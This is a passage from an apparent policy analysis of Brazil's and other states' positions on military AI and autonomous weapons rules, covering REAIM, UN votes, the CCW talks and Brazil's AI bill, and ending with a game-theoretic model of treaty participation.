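| Artemis Accords, 2020 | Space exploration | Signed in 2021 |
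| Declaration on explosive weapons, 2022 | Bombing and shelling in towns | Endorsed |
| REAIM, 2023 | Military AI | Had not signed when the summit closed |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI | Not endorsed |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Frontier AI | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Frontier AI | Not listed |
| REAIM, 2024 | Military AI | Apparently not endorsed |
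| Paris statement, 2025 | Civilian AI | Signed |
| BRICS statement, 2025 | Civilian AI | Signed as host |
| REAIM, 2026 | Military AI | Not endorsed |

Brazil has joined half of these texts. The Artemis Accords are the clearest counterexample, because they are nonbinding and the United States led them. NASA's *List of the Signatories by Date* (2024) shows Brazil as the twelfth country to sign, ahead of France and India. The president at the time was Jair Bolsonaro, whose government was closer to Washington than that of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who took office in January 2023.

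The change of president does not explain the other cases. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *List of endorsing states* (2022) also includes Brazil among the supporters of the declaration on explosive weapons, which asks armies to restrict bombing and shelling in populated areas. Bolsonaro was still in office then, but Lula's government sent a delegation to the first follow-up conference in Norway in April 2024 and signed at Bletchley and Paris. Brazil is willing to sign voluntary texts from outside the UN, including one about how armies fight.

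Apart from the Seoul statement, the texts that Brazil has avoided are all about military AI. Little can be inferred from its absence at Seoul, because the hosts chose the guests and the leaders' declaration had even fewer signatories than the ministers' statement, just ten countries and the European Union according to Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit*. Brazil is also outside the international network of AI safety institutes, but like India it had no institute of its own when the network formed.

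Other governments have sometimes left Brazil out. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains. Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* reports that the pact's 12 members were selected as suppliers of strategic inputs, and that Brazil was not included in the discussion.

Signing the REAIM texts would not have required Brazil to give up anything it wants in Geneva. In REAIM (2023), signatories committed to keeping humans responsible and accountable for decisions and invited states to write national strategies. They also warned that adopting AI too slowly may put a state at a military disadvantage, which a supporter of prohibitions might not want to endorse. But the text contains no prohibitions and does not permit anything the law forbids.

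### Brazil's case against rules made by a few

Brazil has repeatedly argued that the UN should lead on civilian AI. Its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that AI left in the hands of a few actors could seriously harm democracies, and he asked for adequate representation of developing countries, O Mundo Diplomático reported. Celso Amorim, Lula's foreign policy adviser, gave the strategic reason in June 2026. The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that two powers dominate the race and that neither Latin America nor Europe leads it. A country in that position has little influence in a small group of leading states, but it has a vote in the General Assembly.

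The argument appears most fully in the statement on AI that BRICS leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, under Brazil's presidency. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and now includes the UAE. The leaders warned that a proliferation of initiatives could widen the "legitimacy gap" in how the world governs digital technology, and said that states must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, with a real role for developing countries in its decisions.

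In the statement, the leaders also defended each country's right to write its own AI rules. They asked for easier access to AI technology and critical components, and for fair payment for work that AI companies use. They called for prudence on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, but worried mainly that a few actors would control it. They did not mention thresholds of intolerable risk or testing before release, and neither did the later New Delhi declaration.

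Two months later Brazil's deputy ambassador to the UN, Norberto Moretti, welcomed the new global dialogue on AI as a source of "much-needed legitimacy", according to Brazil's Foreign Ministry. He also invited every UN member to endorse the BRICS statement. That statement is a voluntary text by a small group, so Brazil does not object to such groups in principle. The BRICS leaders also accepted that regional frameworks can complement the UN.

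None of this explains Brazil's absence from REAIM, because the BRICS guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". BRICS could hardly have agreed on military AI, since Brazil leads the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons and Russia blocks it. Brazil also missed an obvious chance to explain itself. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) reproduces the views of 31 states that replied by the deadline, including India and Israel but not Brazil.

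The closest Brazil has come to stating a reason for staying outside the declaration is its explanation of a 2023 vote on a different weapon. It abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. A group of states negotiated that treaty in the "Oslo Process" of 2007 and 2008, while the CCW parties were discussing the same weapons. Brazil said it had stayed out of the Oslo Process because a parallel process would weaken the CCW and would not produce "balanced, effective and non-discriminatory" rules. It added that the treaty exempts sophisticated munitions that only a few advanced arms industries can make.

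One could object to REAIM on similar grounds. Its summits run alongside the Geneva talks, and the testing and legal reviews that its supporters favour are easier for rich armies. Brazil's support for the explosive weapons declaration is consistent with this objection, since there were no CCW negotiations on shelling in towns for that declaration to undercut. But Brazil has not made this argument about REAIM in any of these statements, and REAIM is not negotiating a treaty.

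Commercial interests may also explain Brazil's position on cluster munitions. Brazil stresses that it has never used these weapons, but a Brazilian company has made and exported them, and Human Rights Watch found that the Saudi-led coalition had fired Brazilian-made ones in Yemen. Brazil did join the landmine ban, which states also negotiated outside the CCW, and Brazil (2025) called it "a landmark of humanitarian disarmament" at a meeting of its members. Brazil had stopped making landmines before it joined. In both cases, Brazil's view of the forum matched its industry's interests.

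The evidence indicates that Brazil openly prefers the UN for civilian AI and the CCW for autonomous weapons. It does not generally reject voluntary rules written by small groups, and its reasons for avoiding REAIM are unknown.

Brazil's attachment to the CCW could hinder its goal of a treaty. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to seek a mandate for a protocol at the review conference and to continue their efforts if consensus failed, which it did. If the expert group produces only a voluntary text in 2028, Brazil will have to choose between accepting it and supporting the kind of parallel negotiation that it refused to join on cluster munitions.

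### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has also tried to write binding rules at home. The Senate passed a general AI bill, known as PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. Like the European Union's AI Act, it would set stricter duties for riskier uses:

- It would ban some uses outright, including systems by which the state scores citizens on their behaviour.
- Developers and users of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or for access to public services, would have to assess their effects and provide human oversight.
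- People affected by these systems could ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision.
- Developers of the most capable general-purpose models would have to test for and reduce wider risks to society.

The Senate's text also bans AI in autonomous weapons. But it exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban would probably not apply to Brazil's armed forces. Brazil would have a stronger case for binding limits on other armies if its law placed the same limits on its own.

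The bill would also make AI developers pay rights holders for using their work, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). Brazil's presidency had helped put this demand for fair payment into the BRICS statement.

In November 2026 the bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed a vote in June because deputies were still drafting their version and first needed an agreement with the Senate, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). Deputies have meanwhile advanced a narrower consumer bill that would make firms disclose their use of AI, allow human review of automated decisions and audit systems for bias, according to *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* (Mann, 2026).

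If the Chamber passes the general bill, Brazil will place stricter duties on developers of advanced models than any of the summit declarations do. For now, it has no general AI law, and the Geneva talks have not produced the binding treaty it supports.

### Do voluntary declarations help or delay a treaty?

REAIM's defenders see it as a place to develop ideas that the UN can later take up. In REAIM (2026), the signatories describe a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement parallel initiatives. TRANSCEND's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* credits REAIM and the US-led Political Declaration with prompting the UN's first resolution on military AI in 2024. Brazil co-sponsored the follow-up resolution in 2025, so it has benefited from REAIM's work without signing its texts. REAIM also covers targeting software such as Lavender, which Brazil's proposals in Geneva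 would not restrict.

The argument against such declarations is that they give governments an easy substitute for a treaty. A defence ministry can point to its signature when voters or allies ask what it is doing about military AI, and then resist binding commitments.

Signatures give a rough test of whether one kind of rule crowds out the other. Spain's Foreign Ministry lists 22 of the 42 states behind the 2025 joint paper as REAIM endorsers. It also lists Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of Brazil's six partners in the push for a protocol. Those governments evidently see no conflict between the two kinds of rule. The other 23 endorsers on the list did not sign the joint paper, including Türkiye, which has abstained on every autonomous weapons resolution, and the United Kingdom, which reportedly resisted being bound. For some of these states, REAIM may be a substitute for a treaty,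 though they might have opposed a treaty even without REAIM.

The trend also gives little support to the fear that voluntary texts draw governments away from a treaty. Support for negotiations grew in 2026 while REAIM lost signatures, and the reverse would have been more likely if those texts were having that effect.

SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, found that governments weigh the options more carefully than their public debate suggests, and that the debate wrongly makes negotiating a treaty or not seem like the only choice. This criticism is fair for the wider debate about military AI, where a treaty on weapons can coexist with voluntary standards for other systems. It applies less well to the expert group's work in 2027 and 2028, where a voluntary framework and a binding protocol are alternatives for the same weapons. A state that settles for the framework weakens the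 case for the protocol that Brazil wants.

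## Five explanations for opting out, tested against the record

Governments often do not explain why they stay outside a rule. Saudi Arabia gave no reason for its abstentions in 2025, and Brazil has not said why it stays outside REAIM. Officials, campaigners and scholars tend to offer one of five explanations: armed rivals, arms sales, closeness to Washington, resentment of rules that others wrote, or objections to the forum or wording. If one of these is right, other states in the same position should behave the same way. Pakistan, Türkiye and South Korea are useful comparisons because all three endorsed the 2026 REAIM text despite serious security threats.

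### Armed rivals and active conflict

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at the A Coruña summit that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. In such a dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint, whatever the other does, but both would gain if both held back. Brekelmans named Russia and China as the states moving very fast, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

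If fear of rivals keeps states out, those with dangerous neighbours should refuse and those in quiet regions should join. Pakistan contradicts the first prediction. It borders India and has fought wars with it, but it endorsed REAIM and supports a treaty on autonomous weapons. Armenia is a stronger counterexample. In 2020 it lost a war in which Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy many of its tanks. It later endorsed REAIM and, according to Stop Killer Robots, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. South Korea has voted for the resolution every year, although North Korea voted against it in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine endorsed REAIM while at war with Russia.

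The record doesn't support the second half of the explanation either. Brazil has no hostile neighbour but is outside REAIM, and Argentina and Nicaragua abstained in a 2025 vote on autonomous weapons.

A narrower version of the explanation is more convincing. A limit on weapons constrains the stronger side more, so the weaker rival should want it and the stronger one should resist it. SIPRI put India's military spending in 2024 at $86 billion and Pakistan's at about $10 billion. Pakistan's conduct on nuclear weapons also fits. For years it has blocked talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, because the treaty would leave India with the larger stock. Pakistan supports limits that would hold India back but resists those that would lock in India's lead. South Korea doesn't fit even this version, since its conventional forces are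 far more advanced than North Korea's.

These comparisons are limited because none of the texts required any state to give up a weapon. The REAIM text asks states to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so a government that fears its neighbour loses nothing by endorsing it. Pakistan's signature is therefore weak evidence against the idea that rivalry would keep states out of a binding treaty.

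The ban on anti-personnel landmines is better evidence on that question. India, Pakistan and South Korea have not joined it, and the Permanent Mission of India to the UN defends the "legitimate defensive role" of these mines. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, announced that they would leave the ban. These cases show that a threatened government can refuse a rule that removes a weapon it relies on.

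Israel fits the explanation best, though its position predates the war in Gaza. Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* reports that Israel refused to support treaty negotiations in November 2018, along with Russia, the United States and South Korea.

### Arms industries and exports

Journalists usually say that states opt out because they oppose limits on weapons they make. After the November 2026 review conference, AFP reported in The New Indian Express that most states favoured a binding agreement but that countries with the technology were reluctant. Human Rights Watch has made the same connection. Ondřej Rosendorf studied what predicts a state's support for a ban on "killer robots". According to posts about his article collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, he concluded that bringing in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States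 would be "exceedingly difficult" if campaigners kept insisting on prohibition.

The 2025 vote on autonomous weapons supports this account. By SIPRI's count, the eleven largest arms exporters of 2020 to 2024 were the United States, France, Russia, China, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Israel, Spain, South Korea and Türkiye. Five of them voted no or abstained, compared with eight of the other 182 UN members. The difference is smaller without the United States, Russia and China, but two of the remaining eight exporters, Israel and Türkiye, also voted no or abstained.

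The pattern reverses on REAIM. Spain's Foreign Ministry lists 45 endorsers: seven of the eleven exporters and about a fifth of other states. This makes sense if exporters mainly dislike limits on products. The REAIM text describes how military AI can protect soldiers and civilians before it turns to the risks, and the testing it recommends could help a company win over cautious buyers.

Türkiye fits this pattern closely. The Turkish company Baykar has sold armed drones to more than 30 countries. In 2021 a UN panel reported that another Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had been used against retreating fighters in Libya. The panel described it as an autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator orders it to. Türkiye abstains in votes on autonomous weapons but backs the softer texts on military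 AI.

The UAE also makes armed drones and loitering munitions, but its record is the opposite of Türkiye's. It supports the autonomous weapons resolution but not REAIM. An arms industry may give a government a reason for caution, but it evidently does not determine which texts the government avoids.

South Korea shows that an exporter's position can also change. It refused to support treaty negotiations in 2018 but has voted for all the UN resolutions since 2023. Those resolutions are not binding, so it may still oppose a treaty.

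Exports explain the Indian and Saudi records poorly, because both countries are among the world's largest arms importers, although both want to build up their own arms industries. Israel fits best. Its defence exports reached a record of almost $15 billion in 2024, and its refusals have not driven away European customers, who bought more than half of the total even though most European governments support the UN resolution.

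### Alignment with Washington

In 2025 the United States changed its vote on the autonomous weapons resolution from yes to no, and Israel went from abstaining to voting no. Both also voted for the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against the second in 2025. If American influence explains Israel's changes, other states close to Washington should have moved the same way.

The table compares Human Rights Watch's list of states that declined to support the resolution in 2024 with the United Nations' list for 2025. "Presumed yes" again covers states on neither list, a few of which may have been absent.

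| Change on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| Towards opposition | United States (yes to no), Israel (abstained to no), Argentina (presumed yes to abstained), Burundi (presumed yes to no) |
| Towards support | India, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine, Fiji, Syria (all from abstained to presumed yes) |
| Still voting no | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| Still abstaining | China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

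Argentina looks like the strongest case of a state following Washington. Its president, Javier Milei, is an ally of Donald Trump, and in October 2025, weeks before the committee vote, the United States agreed to a $20 billion currency swap to support the peso. In the same session, Argentina was the only state to join Israel and the United States in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. But it only abstained on autonomous weapons, and it was not among the five states that voted no in October 2026. Milei had been in office for a year when Argentina last supported the resolution, so his election alone cannot explain the change to abstaining.

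Most of the changes went the other way. Eight states that had abstained in 2024 stopped abstaining in 2025, including four NATO members and Ukraine, all of which depend heavily on American protection or weapons. Fiji, Micronesia and Palau voted with Israel and the United States on another Middle East resolution that session, but none of them opposed or abstained on the autonomous weapons text.

India moved towards a yes vote while the United States moved towards a no vote. Relations were poor because Trump had imposed 50 per cent tariffs on Indian goods in August 2025, but India attributed its vote to the sponsors' concessions.

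Israel did not follow the United States in earlier years either. It abstained in 2023 and 2024 while the United States voted yes, and it did not sign the first REAIM text in 2023, which the United States endorsed. The American view of a treaty has also changed less than the votes suggest. Human Rights Watch reported that in 2024, the year of its last yes vote, the United States "vigorously opposed" a mandate for negotiations. It is likely that both governments already opposed a treaty and that the change in the American vote made it easier for Israel to say so. In 2024, a no vote would have put Israel alongside only Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

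States can also align with Russia. Computer Weekly lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the five states that voted no in committee in 2023. Belarus, Mali and Niger all had close military ties to Russia. India buys Russian weapons too, but it objected to paragraphs on which Russia only abstained, so it was not simply following Russia.

Several attendees at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS points to fear that the United States might annex Greenland and to older disputes over Ukraine and technology regulation. These tensions could explain why Poland and the Baltic states did not endorse. But Denmark endorsed, even though Greenland is part of its kingdom, and so did Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, which all rely on American security guarantees.

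The Board of Peace, which Trump launched in January 2026, offers another rough test. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published a list of participants in the Board's first meeting, held two weeks after A Coruña. Of the 25 UN members that took part as full members, seven (28 per cent) endorsed REAIM, including Pakistan, Türkiye and Hungary, compared with 23 per cent of other UN members. Closeness to Trump therefore did not visibly deter governments from endorsing. Membership is a loose measure of that closeness, since Dawn's *26 countries, including Pakistan, named founding members of Trump-led 'Board of Peace'* also lists Belarus, Russia's closest ally.

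Transatlantic tension in 2026 cannot explain why India and Brazil did not endorse the first REAIM text in 2023, when the United States and its European allies did.

### Rules made without them

Indian officials have long objected to rules that divide states into those allowed a technology and those denied it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five states as nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967, and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, who later became India's foreign minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests in an essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The same argument applied to AI is that the leading states will write rules that preserve their lead.

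Other governments use similar language about military AI. In 2025 Russia called the UN resolution on the subject an "exclusively Western approach", and Iran said a few countries must not monopolise new technologies, according to UN Transcripts.

India, Pakistan and Israel have responded differently to AI rules, although none of them ever joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is evidence against the explanation that resentment of the nuclear order leads states to opt out. Pakistan endorsed REAIM, while India and Israel did not. On autonomous weapons, Pakistan has voted yes from the start, India has changed its position, and Israel now votes no. The three do act alike on some nuclear questions. According to Reaching Critical Will, all three asked for separate votes on the 2025 resolutions about the nuclear test ban and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

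Brazil has the same grievance but draws a different conclusion. It refused to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1998, calling it discriminatory, and it still has not accepted the stricter inspections that most members allow. Yet Brazil wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which would place the same duties on every party. Resentment of unequal rules can therefore make a state favour law over voluntary declarations. This may be part of why Brazil avoids REAIM, although it has signed other voluntary texts that small groups wrote.

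The REAIM list is mostly European and includes only four African states, which gives some support to the charge that military AI rules are Western. The UN resolution is a stronger test because the Netherlands and South Korea led it as well as REAIM, and a large majority of UN members voted for it. Most developing countries evidently do not reject a text because of who drafted it. They may still prefer one they could debate and amend, or they may lack the staff to follow summits on a subject that barely affects their armies.

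Helping to draft a norm seems to matter more than the nuclear order does. Israel signed the Council of Europe convention it helped write, and India promoted the New Delhi declaration as host. South Korea, the leading example, refused treaty talks in 2018 but later founded REAIM with the Netherlands, which gave it influence over the wording. However, governments usually join a drafting process because they already want the result, so taking part may be a sign of support rather than its cause.

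### The forum and the wording

Governments give this explanation more often than any other. If they mean it, their votes should change when the sponsors meet their objections. India passes that test, since it voted yes after the sponsors removed most of the wording it disliked.

Russia's record does not fit the explanation that states opt out to keep talks in the CCW. In 2023 Russia said that the first autonomous weapons resolution sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The 2025 text supported the CCW talks and ordered no meetings elsewhere, but Russia voted against it. A year later Russia objected to the word "negotiate" inside the CCW. Belarus argued in 2025 that questions of military AI belonged with the CCW's expert group, then voted against a resolution asking that group to finish its work.

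Israel also hardened its vote in the same year that the resolution addressed Israel's main complaint about duplication. The forum was at most a secondary concern for these three governments.

A state can object to one paragraph of a resolution and support the rest, as South Africa did in 2023. In the full Assembly in 2025, 19 states voted against the paragraph on future negotiations or abstained on it, but only 13 voted against the whole resolution or abstained on it. At least six states therefore probably objected to the paragraph but supported the resolution. This makes the Saudi and Turkish abstentions harder to explain by wording alone, especially since neither government said what it wanted to change.

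Wording may have mattered more at A Coruña. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, Dawn reported. The A Coruña text had 20 principles, while the Seoul document was more modest. A few of the missing signatures were only delayed, since 35 states endorsed on the day and ten more did so later. Concreteness does not explain the American refusal very well, because the United States also voted against the 2025 UN resolution, which called for little more than further discussion.

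RSIS rejects another version of the forum explanation, in which the UN resolutions on military AI drew support away from REAIM, arguing that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both and meant them to complement each other. Whatever the sponsors intended, other governments could still treat the UN text as a sufficient alternative. Brazil co-sponsored the UN resolution and stayed outside REAIM, which is consistent with preferring the UN. Türkiye and Pakistan co-sponsored the same resolution and endorsed both the Seoul text and its successor, so the UN route does not necessarily replace the summits.

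### Which explanation fits which state

India's votes on autonomous weapons are the easiest part of the record to explain, because they changed when the text changed. Rivalry with Pakistan and China explains its objection to the word "regional". India's absence from REAIM is harder to explain, since its own national framework contains similar principles. India may be reluctant in general to make commitments about its armed forces, or it may dislike small groups.

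Israel fits several of the explanations. It has armed enemies, a large arms industry and a close ally that changed its vote in the same year, and it also objects to the forum. No other state shares all but one of these features, so comparing Israel with other states cannot separate their effects. Israel was already refusing treaty talks in 2018, so neither the Gaza war nor the American change of 2025 can be the original cause.

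Brazil's preference for the UN and the CCW, which stems from a distrust of unequal rules, best explains its position. The other three explanations explain little, because Brazil has no armed rival, does not follow Washington on these questions and supports limits on weapons despite its own arms industry.

No explanation fits Saudi Arabia well. Its smaller neighbours face the same threats and are also allied with the United States, but they vote yes. Saudi Arabia has not named any wording it wants to change. Its plan to build a domestic arms industry is a possible motive, but the UAE, whose industry is further advanced, votes yes. The UAE's change of vote in 2024 is just as hard to explain.

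Public statements are a poor guide to motive here. A diplomat who wants to protect a drone programme has every reason to talk about the proper forum instead, and an internal memo could easily contradict the speech. Votes are also limited evidence, because one government's votes in successive years are not independent and, with so few cases, a single unusual state can make an explanation look right or wrong. A study of every UN member that measured threats, exports and closeness to Washington separately could better distinguish the causes, although it would still rely on votes that have little consequence for the governments casting them.

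Different motives should lead to different demands in the Geneva talks of 2027 and 2028. A government that fears a rival will want a treaty to take effect only when that rival joins. One protecting its arms sales will care most about definitions and exemptions for weapons already on the market. One that resents unequal rules will ask for access to technology in return for restraint. A government whose real objection is to the wording should be willing to propose wording it could accept.

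## Three views on whether rules can work without these states

Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons disagree about how much it matters if India, Israel or Saudi Arabia stays outside an agreement. Campaigners think willing states should write a treaty by majority vote and use it to put pressure on the rest. India and Switzerland defend consensus, arguing that rules achieve little unless the main military powers accept them. A more pessimistic view is that the great powers decide the outcome and middle powers have only a marginal effect. These views draw on theories about why states join agreements and keep them, which scholars developed mostly by studying the environment, trade and human rights.

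### A treaty among willing states

The fullest version of the campaigners' case is Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It proposes negotiations outside the CCW, either at an independent conference or through the UN General Assembly. States would have to commit to the goal of a binding treaty before they could take part fully. The negotiations would have a deadline, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes over the text. The initial commitment is the most important part, because it keeps governments that oppose a treaty from weakening it during the negotiations, though they could still join later.

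The option of a vote can change behaviour even if nobody uses it, because a delegation that knows others can outvote it has a reason to settle. The negotiators who banned landmines and cluster munitions could decide by a two-thirds vote but never needed to. Under consensus, a delegation loses little by refusing. Human Rights Watch adds that consensus does not treat states equally, since a great power can block a text with little worry, but a small state that does so may alienate its allies.

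Human Rights Watch expects some of the states that build these weapons to join treaty negotiations, despite the obvious objection that they would stay away. More than half the states with stockpiles of cluster munitions joined the negotiations on those weapons. It also expects a treaty to affect the states that stay away by stigmatising the weapons. Allies may refuse to operate alongside an army that uses a banned weapon, banks may stop lending to the weapon's makers, and each use becomes a scandal. A voluntary code could have the opposite effect, because it would make any weapon that met the code look acceptable.

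The American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how such pressure builds in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). At first, committed individuals and a few governments have to persuade others one by one. After a tipping point, states adopt the norm quickly, often without much pressure at home, because they want other governments to regard them as respectable. Eventually most people take the norm for granted. They found that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that these must include some "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For landmines, the critical states were those that made or used them, such as Britain and France, which adopted the norm in 1997.

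A third of the UN's members is 65 states. The October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons received 163 votes, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Both figures exceed the one-third threshold, but they probably overstate adoption, since voting for a non-binding text commits a state to little. The threshold is also only a rule of thumb, drawn from a few norms that did spread.

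The critical states are harder to win over, since the United States, Russia, Israel and China all withheld their support in 2025. But the theory does not require every critical state's support, and Britain, France, Germany and South Korea have all voted yes. These arms producers give the campaigners their best chance of reaching a tipping point. If Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding text in November 2026, as BriefTea reported, that was a bigger setback for the campaigners than anything India has done.

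Stigma may also be weaker for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that these weapons are any system set to work in a certain way, not a class of object like landmines. Anyone who digs up a landmine can recognise it, but the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether a person approved the attack, so an army that broke the norm could often deny it.

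Supporters of a treaty also disagree about when to leave the CCW. In August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the coming review conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. After the conference failed to start negotiations, Max Tegmark, who chairs a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Tariq Rauf, the former nuclear agency official, told Deen the choice would depend on whether the Geneva talks of 2027 and 2028 produce meaningful results.

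### Consensus with the main military users

India and Switzerland would rather have a modest rule that the United States, Russia and China accept than a strict one that those three ignore. India (2024) also told the CCW parties in November 2024 that working on autonomous weapons within the convention strengthens it and helps it deal with new technology. India regards the expert group's existing principles as a "powerful norm" because they confirm that autonomous weapons are not exempt from humanitarian law.

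India's landmine policy is the best evidence that a modest rule can change what a large army does. India has not joined the mine ban, but India (2025) told the First Committee that it had met its obligations under the weaker CCW protocol by ending production of undetectable mines and making all its existing mines detectable. Deminers can therefore find Indian mines after a war, but the mines can still kill civilians until they are cleared.

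The Swiss case puts more weight on keeping the great powers in the talks. Reto Wollenmann, a senior adviser on AI at Switzerland's foreign ministry, says the CCW talks are one of the last processes on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together, and that this has great value in itself. WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026) notes that the United States still attends, although it has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council. It also reports on the American military's reliance on AI, which helped choose about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. A treaty without the United States would not restrict that practice, but even if the United States joined, a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover most targeting software.

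Requiring consensus can delay a treaty, and the Swiss government knowingly accepted this in 2026. According to Jurist, it argued that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Switzerland had been less patient in 2021, when it and 15 other states said at the review conference that parties should not abuse consensus and should invoke it to protect their positions only as a last resort. Human Rights Watch, which reproduces the statement, cites several later delays, including a week of talks in March 2022 in which Russia's objections to the agenda took up the first two days.

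India's conduct raises doubts about what it wants from the forum. It calls the expert group inclusive, but in July 2022 it joined Russia in trying to stop campaign groups from commenting on the group's draft report, according to Human Rights Watch. The chair let the campaigners continue. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by IDSA, a defence research institute funded by the Indian government, describes India as promoting "flexible, voluntary commitments". Officially, India says nobody should prejudge the outcome. If the institute is right, India sees consensus as a way to reach a voluntary text rather than a slower route to a treaty.

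### How far the great powers decide

Realist political scientists argue that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions have little independent effect on what states do. On this view, rules on autonomous weapons will appear when the United States, Russia and China want them, and the positions of India or Brazil will at most change the details.

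The review conference of November 2026 is strong evidence for this view. According to Løvold, a dozen states wanted to finish a protocol in one year, but Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind, and the pro-treaty majority had to drop the word. If India, Israel and Saudi Arabia had joined that majority, Russia and the United States could still have blocked it.

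Russia also seems able to stand apart with few consequences. It was one of three states to vote against the 2024 resolution, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) records that it also opposed ten paragraphs individually. Its influence in Geneva was undiminished two years later.

But smaller states had more say over the content of the outcome than this account allows, though within limits set by the great powers. At the conference's opening reception, Wollenmann showed other diplomats a compromise he had drafted on his phone, under which states would prepare negotiations now and decide later whether the result would be legally binding. He showed it to a Peruvian colleague before approaching the Americans and Russians. The final text also postponed the question of legal form, but it dropped the reference to negotiations.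 Peru's ambassador had written the earlier draft mandate, which Løvold reports would have provided 15 days of negotiation in each of the two years.

A determined middle power can also use the consensus rule to block progress on a treaty, as Pakistan has done for years on fissile material. Holdouts such as India have not needed to do this on autonomous weapons, because Russia and the United States already have. If those two agreed to a treaty, the objections of middle powers would start to matter, both during negotiations and afterwards, since Israel, Türkiye and the UAE also make and sell these weapons. The great-power view therefore explains the present deadlock better than it would explain an agreement.

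### Why states stay out of treaties that help them

Scott Barrett, an American economist, studied why states free-ride, gaining from other states' restraint without restraining themselves. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) he looked for agreements in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

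Suppose ten identical states each choose whether to restrain themselves. A state that does so lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If *n* states restrain themselves, each of them receives *n* − 4 and each of the others receives *n*.

| States that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
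| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | – |

A state that abandons restraint saves 4 and loses only 1, whatever the others do. Without a treaty, all ten states therefore refuse restraint and receive nothing, although each would receive 6 if they all accepted it. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described at A Coruña, with ten players instead of two.

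Now suppose that a treaty takes effect only if at least five states belong to it, and that five join. Each member gains 5 − 4 = 1. If one left, the treaty would lapse and that state would gain 0, so all five stay. An outsider gains 5 but would gain only 6 − 4 = 2 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty is stable, but each outsider gains five times as much as each member, and the ten states together gain 30 instead of the 60 that universal restraint would bring.

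Requiring all ten states for the treaty to continue would probably not keep them all in, because the threat to end it if one left is not believable. Each state receives 6 if all ten stay. If one left, the other nine would still gain 5 each by continuing, so they would probably amend the treaty and carry on, and the state that left would receive 9. The same thing happens at every size down to six members. With five members, a departure would leave four states that gain nothing by continuing, so they would stop.

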